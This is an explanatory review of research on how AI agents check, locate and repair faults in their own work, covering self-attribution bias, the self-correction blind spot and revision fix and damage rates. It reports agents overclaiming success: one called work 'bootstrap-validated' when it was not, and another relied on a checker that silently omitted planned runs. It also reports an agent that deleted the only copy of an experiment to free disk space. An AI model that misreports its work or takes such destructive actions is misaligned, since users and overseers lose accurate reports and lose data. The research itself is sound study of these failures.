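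RIDAR reads the transcript section by section and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, limits and results. It checks each plan, experiment, claim and use of a source against this notebook. In the version that runs after the work is finished, one model flags possible violations, and a different model checks them and looks for any the first one missed.

Siow and colleagues compared this version's findings with those of 17 AI researchers, who had annotated 60 transcripts. RIDAR found 83% of the violations that the researchers identified, and 87% of its findings matched theirs. Another language model matched the findings, so the scores depend partly on that model's accuracy.

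A change can make an earlier check out of date, as one of RIDAR's findings in a larger collection shows. An agent had combined several image-recognition models and tested its selection on 40 random resamples of the data. It later added another model without repeating the test. Its final report still called the selection "bootstrap-validated" and said that the core models had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples. Only one had, while two others had appeared in 62.5% and 55%, and the new model had not been in the test.

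The version of RIDAR that runs during the work sends the agent feedback when it finds a violation. If the agent tries to finish, RIDAR keeps the session open until it has reviewed the remaining steps and returned any new objections, within limits on time and correction rounds. In 60 pairs of runs, an average of 9.4 violations remained at the end with feedback, compared with 14.9 without it.

The version of RIDAR that runs after the work is finished counted those violations. It uses the same rules, and the same model to propose violations, as the version that gave feedback during the work, so the agents may have corrected mainly the kinds of problems that RIDAR can detect. People counting the violations could find a smaller improvement. In eight of the 60 pairs, the run with feedback ended with more violations than the run without it. RIDAR had failed to detect most of the problems in those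 runs while the agent was working. In a few cases, the agent had received the right feedback but corrected the error in only one of several places, or reintroduced it later.

### A completion check that left out planned work

An agent can also base a check on the same mistake the check is meant to find. Lee and colleagues describe a paper for which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions with a parameter set to 6 and to 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families only at 7.

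The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete and that no outputs were missing. Those 41 runs had finished, but the four runs planned at setting 6 had never started, and the checker missed them because they weren't on its list. The agent kept relying on the checker's result in later reviews. Comparing the list with the original plan would have shown that the four runs were missing.

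The agents had several chances to notice such omissions. When an agent stopped, the harness could restart it up to five times and prompt it to assess its work, until the agent judged its submission complete. Even so, only one of the 135 submissions contained everything the task required, and 128 had missing or inadequate files or records.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the transcripts. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted limited checks as proof of broader success or had ignored contrary evidence, which they call lenient self-verification. Nearly all the submissions in the benchmark were faulty, so the figure can't show how often agents are too lenient about sound work. A stricter reading of the checker's output would not have helped with the missing runs, because the error was in the list of runs it checked.

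## How well models find faults in their own output

An agent can approve its own faulty work for reasons other than leniency, despite the label "lenient self-verification". Suppose the charity's agent reviews its export and reports no problems. It may not have noticed that the total is wrong. It may have noticed an odd total but traced it to the wrong part of the code. Or it may have seen that the export ignores negative entries and dismissed this as minor, although it would have objected to the same code from somebody else. Stricter reviewing would prevent only the last of these failures. Researchers have studied noticing, locating and judging faults mostly in separate experiments.

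### Rating a patch in the session that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models for leniency, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by keeping the work the same and changing only how the model received it. To study correctness, they had models write patches for SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported to software projects. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common, and used each problem's official tests to determine which patches worked.

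The models rated the patches on a ten-point scale under three conditions. In the fresh-context condition, the patch appeared in a user's message, with no sign of who had written it. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appeared as the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect rater gets 1. They report 0.99 for the baseline, 0.89 for ratings in the same turn, and 0.92 for ratings one turn later.

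The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. Adding a point to every rating would not have changed it, because the patches would have stayed in the same order. A developer therefore can't fully correct the problem by requiring a higher score before accepting a patch.

Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. They found the bias in all ten models they tested, though not every model showed it on every kind of task.

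The paper describes the baseline inconsistently. In the main text, 0.99 is the result for a model's own patches in a fresh context. But the accompanying graph compares GPT-5 rating its own code with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, and a later passage gives 0.99 as the score for patches the rating model didn't write. If the main text is right, a fresh context explains the whole difference. If not, some of the difference may come from using a different reviewer or different patches. The three numbers come from a comparison involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so they are not averages for the ten models.

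Another test by Khullar and colleagues gives clearer support for using a fresh context. For each pairing of a rater with a model that wrote patches, they calculated how much the ratings rose when the patch appeared as the rater's own previous reply. The increase was largest when the rater had written the patch, and it was often small or absent when another model had. The format alone therefore doesn't explain the bias. They suggest that writing something commits a model to it in a way that affects its later judgement, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

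Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. The researchers showed the model the same patch in a fresh context and described it as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering didn't consistently reduce the bias. Both tests used ratings of security risk, so the results for correctness could differ.

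Developers can easily miss the bias when they test a reviewer on stored patches, because other models or people usually wrote those patches. The reviewer may score close to 0.99 on them and do worse on its own code in use. The experiments also don't show how large the bias is in long sessions. Their patches came from single attempts, whereas a working agent may have spent hours on a change and seen many test results before reviewing it.

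### Preferring one's own text

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, in which a model favours its own text when choosing among alternatives. A model that judges its own version of the export better than another isn't necessarily wrong, because a stronger model may have written the better one. With self-attribution bias, the rating changes even though the text stays the same, so a difference in quality can't explain the change.

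The two problems may also need different remedies. Research that Khullar and colleagues cite links self-preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. A fresh context doesn't change the text, so this preference could remain. The same literature includes evidence that models favour the output of related models, which is a reason to choose a second reviewer from a different family.

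Not every study finds self-preference. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, 2026) had four older open models write solutions to 100 small programming tasks in C. Each model then judged its own solutions and those of the other three. The models were very poor at detecting errors and showed no sign of favouring their own code, though some gave mostly the same verdict whatever the code was like, which would have made a preference hard to see. They did much better at repairing code after the researchers told them which tests had failed.

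### The self-correction blind spot

A model may be able to correct an error in a user's message and still leave the same error in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same wrong answer either in the user's message, alongside the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer was 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the mistake was in the user's message, but ended without a correction when the mistake was in its own reply.

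Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly answered 97.4% of a set of word problems when the error was in the user's message, and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot on those problems was 1 − 65.5/97.4, or about 33%. A model that was equally accurate in both cases would score zero.

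The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't produce long reasoning before they answer. The models left errors in their own replies uncorrected even on questions that need no calculation, such as which letter follows A.

| Type of question | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's own reply | Corrected in its own reply after adding "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
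| School mathematics with planted errors (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model answers (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so in most of these cases the models could correct the error but didn't start to without the prompt. Tsui attributes this to the training examples, which are mostly polished answers and rarely include a writer making a mistake, noticing it and correcting it.

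Tsui also examined activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, in two small models. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of the error in both versions, averaged the difference between them, and used it to shift the activations for the model's own errors towards those for a user's errors. A moderate shift raised the share of its own errors in school mathematics that Llama-3.1-8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size left the rate at 1.9%. The apparent source of the error therefore affects whether the model corrects it, although the rate remained below the 65.2% this model reached when the error really was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

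The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the errors and nobody asked the models to check anything. The two versions also differ in more than apparent authorship, since a model begins a new reply when the error comes from a user but has to interrupt itself when the error is in its own reply. When the charity's staff member asks for an audit, the agent also begins a new reply, so the blind spot in its original form may not apply.

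A smaller test used real mistakes that three small open models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as part of a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught the mistakes in this small share the first time but didn't. The rest may have been too hard for them, in which case making the work look like somebody else's would not help. Larger models could do better, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from changing the apparent author.

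Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. In some cases they corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. Tsui measured whether a model corrects itself as it writes. Khullar and colleagues, who found that extra reasoning didn't reduce self-attribution bias, measured how a model rates work it has already finished. Both findings can hold, since a model could recover from a slip in its reasoning and still rate the final patch too highly.

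The evidence for recent models is limited. The newest closed model that Tsui tested for the blind spot was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, which averaged 41.4% across the three sets of questions. Most closed models don't let researchers write the beginning of a reply, so this experiment can't easily include them. The newest models in the study of self-attribution bias date from August 2025. Neither study can establish how large these effects are in the models that people use as agents in late 2026.

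### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An agent that knows its result is wrong still has to find out why. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 recorded runs of agents repairing software, carrying out command-line tasks or analysing biological data. Each step in a run contained the agent's reasoning, its action and the result.

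Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision, rather than just reading something, and that decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the first two people's agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

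The researchers then asked six models to find the first mistake in some of these runs. The runs came from other agents, so the results measure how well the models find mistakes in work that is not their own.

| Model | Software repair, exact step | Software repair, within three steps | Command line, exact step | Biology, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
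| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

No model found the exact step in more than a third of the faulty runs in software repair or on the command line. The models did better on biology, but there were only 38 faulty biology runs, and they were shorter, averaging about 12 steps compared with 28 in software repair. An exact match is a strict standard, since people sometimes disagreed about the step. Even so, the best model came within three steps in fewer than half of the faulty software runs.

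Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on software repair largely because it failed to flag most of the faulty runs. The published percentages imply that it flagged 97 of 306 and named the right step in 22 of those, while GPT-5.5 flagged 251 and named the right step in 67. In the runs they flagged, the two models were about equally good at locating the mistake.

Rahman and colleagues' scores give only weak support for their conclusion that it is much easier to tell that a run went wrong than to tell where. The models they tested had trouble noticing faults as well as locating them. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score for detecting faulty software runs, 69.9%, but it also flagged 161 of the 294 sound runs. Flagging every run would have scored 67.5%, because about half of the runs were faulty. On the command line, where three quarters of the runs were faulty, the best model scored 88.2%, and flagging every run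 would have scored 85.7%.

Locating the first mistake is difficult partly because the visible errors often come later. Invalid commands and other faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong. For example, an agent may assume that a tool is installed and then issue several commands that fail because it isn't. Correcting those commands one at a time leaves the false assumption in place.

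Mistakes also tended to follow other mistakes. In software repair, 3.0% of the steps that came after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that came after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Yet about 84% of the failed runs in these two groups ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so a reviewer who reads only the last few steps could easily miss the cause.

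In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up over several weak decisions, and the researchers found no decisive first mistake.

### Why coding agents recover more often

To see whether agents noticed their own mistakes, Rahman and colleagues had two Gemini models read the reasoning that followed the first mistake in each run. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged the error. When it did, it was usually reacting to an error message. Agents noticed the mistake without one in only about one run in seven. They failed to complete the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

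In their reasoning, software repair agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they went on to solve the task 72% of the time. Command-line agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers call the command-line group "computer use", although its agents typed commands rather than clicking through ordinary applications.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Suppose a coding agent wrongly believes that a function returns a list. A test fails, the agent changes the code, and the test passes. The agent has repaired the effect of its mistake, perhaps without identifying the false belief behind it. An agent setting up a server may learn from an error message that something is wrong, but nothing confirms when it has found the right setting, so it can try one change after another without getting closer to a solution.

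This explanation is plausible but unproven. The two groups of tasks came from different test collections and may also have differed in difficulty. "Recovery" means only that the agent eventually solved the task, so it can include cases where the mistake was harmless. The researchers call the comparison directional, and their paper still marks some of the analyses behind it as pending.

Feedback also covers only what somebody thought to test. In one run that the official check scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which Gemini model judged them.

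### What a second reviewer can remove

The evidence on self-attribution bias supports reviewing the work in a new session. Asking a follow-up question in the old session is easier and often cheaper, because the provider can reuse the model's processing of the earlier conversation. But it leaves the work in the model's own earlier turns, which is the setup that produced the inflated ratings.

A new session can still include the transcript of the work. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action to be judged into a new context, where the model reads them as material from a user. The reviewer needs the transcript to check the agent's report of its work. To judge the code, it could first see only the request and the files, and receive the transcript later, so that it forms its own view before reading the agent's reasons for the design. This order is a reasonable precaution,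 but none of these studies tested it.

Using a reviewer from another model family can remove more of the bias, including some of the preference for familiar wording. But an independent reviewer can still miss many faults. In the study of agent runs, all six models were reviewing other agents' work, and they usually missed the first mistake. Claude Mythos 5 missed about half of the logic bugs in other people's code when Anthropic didn't tell it which rule to check.

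Some of the missing skill may be specific to the task. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model, on labelled runs and used it to choose among several attempts at each task. Its choices succeeded on 90.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line problems, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing from the same attempts. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench, where Scout scored 78.0% and Gemini 75.8%. Choosing the best of several attempts is easier than repairing the only one, so these figures don't show how well Scout would review a single piece of work.

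A fresh reviewer given the same vague request could still look in the same places as the original agent. It may need a more specific question to make it look elsewhere, as in KatanaLarp's experiment.

### Misunderstandings that reviewers share

These changes may not expose a shared misunderstanding of the task. A new copy of the model could read the charity's request, see code that skips donations marked as refunded, and conclude that the code does what the staff member wanted. A model from another company could reach the same conclusion, because the request doesn't mention partial refunds and the code makes the narrower reading look natural.

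This is an argument about how such errors arise, which these studies didn't measure. Their tests and labels can show that a patch or a step was wrong, but the researchers didn't separate misread requests from coding mistakes when they compared reviewers. Still, Sion and April's point about a builder who misreads a specification also applies to a reviewer. If both misread it the same way, their agreement adds little evidence that the code is right.

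A fresh reviewer could still catch the assumption if it looks at how the application stores refunds before reading the export code. It might then find the negative entries and check what they mean. The staff member could make this more likely by including a worked example of a partial refund in the request. Any reviewer could then run that example and see the error, even if it had first interpreted "refunds" the same way as the agent that wrote the code.

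## What happens when a model revises its own answer

When a reviewer finds a fault, the model that made the mistake often has to repair it. Revising can also spoil work that was right. If the charity's agent corrects the partial refunds by changing a shared function, it may fix the yearly export but break the monthly summary. Whether a round of revision is worthwhile depends on how often the model repairs wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how many of each it starts with.

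### The arithmetic of one round

Suppose a model answers a large set of questions and then revises every answer once. Let *a* be its accuracy before the revision, meaning the share of its answers that are right. The fix rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right. The damage rate, *d*, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After one round, the accuracy is:

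a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets a fraction a of its answers right before revising them. If revision spoils a fraction d of the right answers and repairs a fraction f of the wrong ones, the model's accuracy afterward is a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f. The first term is the right answers that survive the revision, and the second is the wrong answers that the model repairs. Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)f is greater than ad, which means that the model repairs more answers than it spoils.

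A model with a fix rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.05 is six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but revising can still lower its accuracy if enough of its first answers were already right. If 800 of 1,000 answers start out right, the model repairs 60 and spoils 40, so its accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82. If 900 start out right, only 100 are left to repair. The model repairs 30 of them and spoils 45 of the right ones, so its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885.

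If both rates stayed the same in every round, the two models would approach the same accuracy. Accuracy stops changing when ad = (1 − a)f, which gives a = f/(f + d), or 0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.857 here. Each round multiplies the gap between a model's accuracy and this value by 1 − f − d, or 0.65, so most of the change comes in the early rounds. A single round of revision raises a model's accuracy if it starts below f/(f + d) and lowers it if it starts above.

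In practice, both rates vary. A model tends to fix its easiest mistakes first, so the fix rate falls in later rounds as the harder ones remain. Some right answers are also more likely to be changed than others. Both rates depend on the instructions too, because a model that is quicker to find problems will change more answers, both right and wrong. The formula is therefore more reliable for the next round than for much later ones.

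### Revision without outside help

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model relies only on its own judgement. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with access to the review, without being told whether the first answer was right.

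| Model and type of question | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, school mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense multiple choice | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common-sense multiple choice | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

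In every row, the model would have done better to keep its first answers. GPT-4 answered 200 of the mathematics questions. It got 191 right at first and 183 after the first round of revision, so it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on the multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options there often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may push it towards a different one.

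The results were much better when the researchers used an answer key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% in mathematics and GPT-4 reached 97.5%. The key prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so any repair raises the score. But anyone who has the key already has the right answers and doesn't need the model's.

Kamoi and colleagues found that this explained some of the earlier successes. A method called RCI used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. In one experiment, another method called Reflexion gave the model feedback based on whether its answer matched the correct one. Other studies had started from needlessly poor first attempts. Self-Refine, for example, gave the model faulty examples or instructions for its first answer and proper ones only for the revision.

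Huang and colleagues show how much a weak first prompt can affect the results when a model must write text containing certain words. With the prompts from the Self-Refine study, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revision lowered that to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was producing reliable feedback. Models could usually improve an answer when given such feedback, but they couldn't reliably produce it themselves, except on tasks where checking is unusually easy.

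### What a reliable checker adds

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, measured separately how much the check and the criticism helped. They gave GPT-4 100 examples of each of four kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, it had to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same problem disguised with unfamiliar names.

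GPT-4 could revise each answer for up to 15 rounds. In one arrangement, it also judged its own answers and wrote the criticism. In others, the judge was a sound verifier, an ordinary program that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Finally, the researchers removed the criticism and the history, and repeatedly asked GPT-4 the original question until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

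| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Verifier gives only a verdict | Verifier names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

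GPT-4 did worse at three of the four puzzles when it judged its own answers, mainly because it rejected correct ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A model that rejects nearly every correct answer will usually end on a wrong one, however many rounds it gets. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans, and self-critique raised its score.

Fresh attempts did about as well as revised ones on most of the puzzles, as long as the verifier chose which answer to keep. They also used fewer tokens, since the prompt didn't grow with each failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because the content of the feedback clearly helped there. Naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% when the feedback said only whether the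 answer was correct and 72% for 25 fresh attempts.

### What later models changed

These experiments used models from 2023. Tsui's results suggest that later reasoning models can correct some of their mistakes before they answer. These models also seem to make better use of repeated feedback. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini kept improving their programs over several rounds, while models without extended reasoning soon stopped improving. All the models had more trouble repairing mistakes in a program's logic than invalid code or crashes.

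Despite the improvement in newer models, another round of revision can still lower their accuracy. *Law And Order* (2026) studied systems that translate tax law into formal rules. Ordinary self-debugging, where a model repairs its own translation over several rounds, worked well with the strongest models tested, but with GPT-5.5, accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell substantially from one round to the next.

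Much of the newer evidence also concerns revision with external feedback, so it doesn't overturn the early results on intrinsic self-correction. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still hold that a model can't reliably improve its reasoning without such feedback, though they add no new experiments. Developers can train models specifically to correct themselves, which differs from prompting an ordinary model to review its answer.

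*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) examines where repair loops succeed. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs in Python and Java for four sets of tasks, and automatic tests checked whether the programs worked. For each task, a model wrote five initial programs, then had up to ten attempts to repair a program that failed.

The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. After that attempt, the programs that eventually recovered were passing 46 percentage points more of the tests than those that never recovered. About 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed the same for ten attempts.

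When the researchers gave a model the full history of its attempts, the recovery rate didn't improve overall, and it fell by 7.5 percentage points on the harder of two sets of competition-style problems. The share of unrecovered programs that stayed the same rose to about 49%.

Solving the same task in another of its five initial attempts was the best predictor that a model would repair a failed program. The model was 36 times as likely to repair the program if at least one of the five attempts had passed than if all five had failed. The share of tests the program already passed was a much weaker predictor. A nearly finished program can therefore be a poor candidate for repair if the model can't write the missing part.

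This finding also makes repair look less useful. When one of five first attempts passes the tests, the user can take that program. Repair would be most useful when all five fail, but it rarely worked in those cases. These figures combine GPT-4 with two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show how either newer model performed individually.

### Repairing programs that already work

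A study that starts with only failing programs can measure how often a model fixes faulty code, but not how often it breaks correct code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured both in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* by giving models correct programs as well as faulty ones. They asked a model to fix any bugs in 40 human-written programs for each of 20 competition problems. They then gave each edited program back to the model with the same instructions, for up to 100 rounds.

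The model had no test results and no record of earlier rounds. It was told that the program might contain no bugs. In one version of the experiment, it rewrote the whole file. In the other, it could either replace a single passage per round to fix the most important bug or answer that there were no bugs. After each round, hidden tests checked whether the program was correct.

The rates below come from runs in which the model always chose its most likely next word. They cover every round of each run.

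| Model and type of edit | Program at the start | Fix rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | Faulty | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | Faulty | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | Faulty | 0.4% | 44.0% |
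| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | Faulty | 1.9% | 6.3% |

The damage rate is higher in seven of the eight rows. If Gemini's rates for one-passage edits stayed constant, f/(f + d) would be between 8% and 18%, depending on the row, and a large collection of mostly correct programs would end up mostly broken. The rates also differ between runs that began with correct programs and runs that began with faulty ones, so a single pair of constant rates doesn't describe even one model.

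Many runs never settled on an answer. In one, Gemini wrote that a program miscalculated the length of part of an address, and that the length should be "l - k + 1". The program already used that expression, and Gemini's edit replaced it with "l - k". In the next round, Gemini criticised "l - k + 1", which was no longer in the program, and then put it back. Without tests or a history, nothing stopped it from repeating the two edits forever. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct program and a faulty one, so the result would depend only on the round in which the process stopped.

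Whole-file edits produced fewer cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep a program's logic consistent when it rewrites the whole program, while a model that changes one passage may have to adjust other parts in the next round to compensate.

The researchers also found that a single internal signal in Qwen affected how much it edited. They compared the model's activations for programs it confidently judged faulty with those it confidently judged correct. Shifting the activations away from the "faulty" pattern stopped all editing, so the model spoiled no correct programs but also repaired no faulty ones. A general instruction to be more careful or more critical could involve the same trade-off, because a model that can't tell faulty programs from correct ones can only edit more of both or fewer of both.

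These conditions are harsh, and both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The programs were also short, and people wrote them, so the models weren't revising their own work. The rates shouldn't be applied to a current agent that runs tests after each change. They do suggest that the common instruction "find and fix any bugs" is risky when nothing outside the model can establish that none are left.

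### Later rounds on larger projects

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did have such information. Its 20 tasks involve projects averaging 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code, and each task would take an expert over 1,000 minutes on average. One set of tests checks the new requirements, and another checks that existing features still work. An agent passes a task only if it passes every test in both sets.

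In the self-correction experiment, the agent received test results after its first and second rounds and could revise its work. Feng and colleagues also measured separate attempts without feedback, and attempts in which a person supplied a plan but no code.

| Arrangement | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 15.0% in 8.8 minutes | 16.7% in 17.6 minutes |
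| At least one success in three separate attempts | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Three rounds with test feedback | 40.0% in 26.7 minutes | 55.0% in 43.8 minutes |
| One attempt with a person's plan | 41.7% in 10.7 minutes | 58.3% in 15.4 minutes |

The paper's abstract calls the gains from self-correction marginal, but agents that corrected their work passed 2.5 to just over 3 times as many tasks as in a single attempt. The extra time alone can't explain the gains, because three separate attempts, which would take about as long for Codex and longer for Claude Code, succeeded on far fewer tasks. An agent that starts over on tasks this large has to redo everything it had already got right.

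However, the feedback was unusually good because it came from the same tests that decided the final score. The agents could keep working on exactly the requirements they would be marked on. The charity's agent has no such tests for partial refunds, so feedback would help it less, and passing its existing tests would be weaker evidence of success.

The agents completed more of the new requirements with each round, but they didn't always preserve existing features. Between the second and third rounds, the share of tasks in which every existing feature still worked fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85% to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

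With 20 tasks, one task is worth five percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Both agents whose scores fell still scored above their single-attempt average. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent in its last round may make wider changes to satisfy the remaining requirements and so break something that worked. That is plausible and a good reason to repeat the old tests in every round, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

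Feng and colleagues also read the records of 50 failed runs. Agents commonly made a superficial change, ran the same command, got the same error and tried again until they reached their limit. In other runs, the agent edited correct code when the problem was in the environment, meaning the installed software and settings the code depended on. In both cases, the agent had external feedback but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

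### Do stronger models repair worse?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the strongest of three models tested was the worst at correcting its own mistakes. Li gave the models 500 of the harder problems from a school mathematics collection, then asked each to check and correct the answers it had got wrong.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
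|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong when asked | 17 (56.7%) | 137 (81.5%) | 15 (10.1%) |
| Corrected in one revision | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 (20.0%) | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) |

Later work, such as *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), has repeated the paradox as a general finding. The evidence from a single revision is weak, because DeepSeek made only 30 mistakes, and correcting three more would have made its fix rate match GPT-3.5's. The difference after three rounds is much larger and is unlikely to be due to chance.

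A model can have a lower fix rate than another without being worse at repair, because each model is repairing a different set of mistakes. In an invented example, a weak model gets 30 problems wrong, 24 of medium difficulty and six hard. On a second try, it corrects eight of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, a fix rate of 27%. A stronger model solves all the medium problems the first time, fails on the same six hard ones, and then corrects one of them, a fix rate of 17%. The stronger model did better on both kinds of problem, but its fix rate is lower because all its mistakes were on hard problems.

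Li favours a similar explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. In Li's data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly. This gives the hypothesis some support, but each model classified its own errors, and nobody checked the labels. The published shares for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't come from a total of 30 errors, so they must be based on fewer.

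A fairer comparison gives different models the same mistakes. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) came close to this by having stronger models explain the errors in weaker models' programs. GPT-3.5 made more successful repairs with GPT-4's explanations than with its own, so the stronger model was better at least at diagnosing faulty programs. The difference in recovery between tasks in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* also fits the view that the difficulty of the remaining problem matters most. *Law And Order* found self-debugging more stable in stronger models, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models were generally worse at repair.

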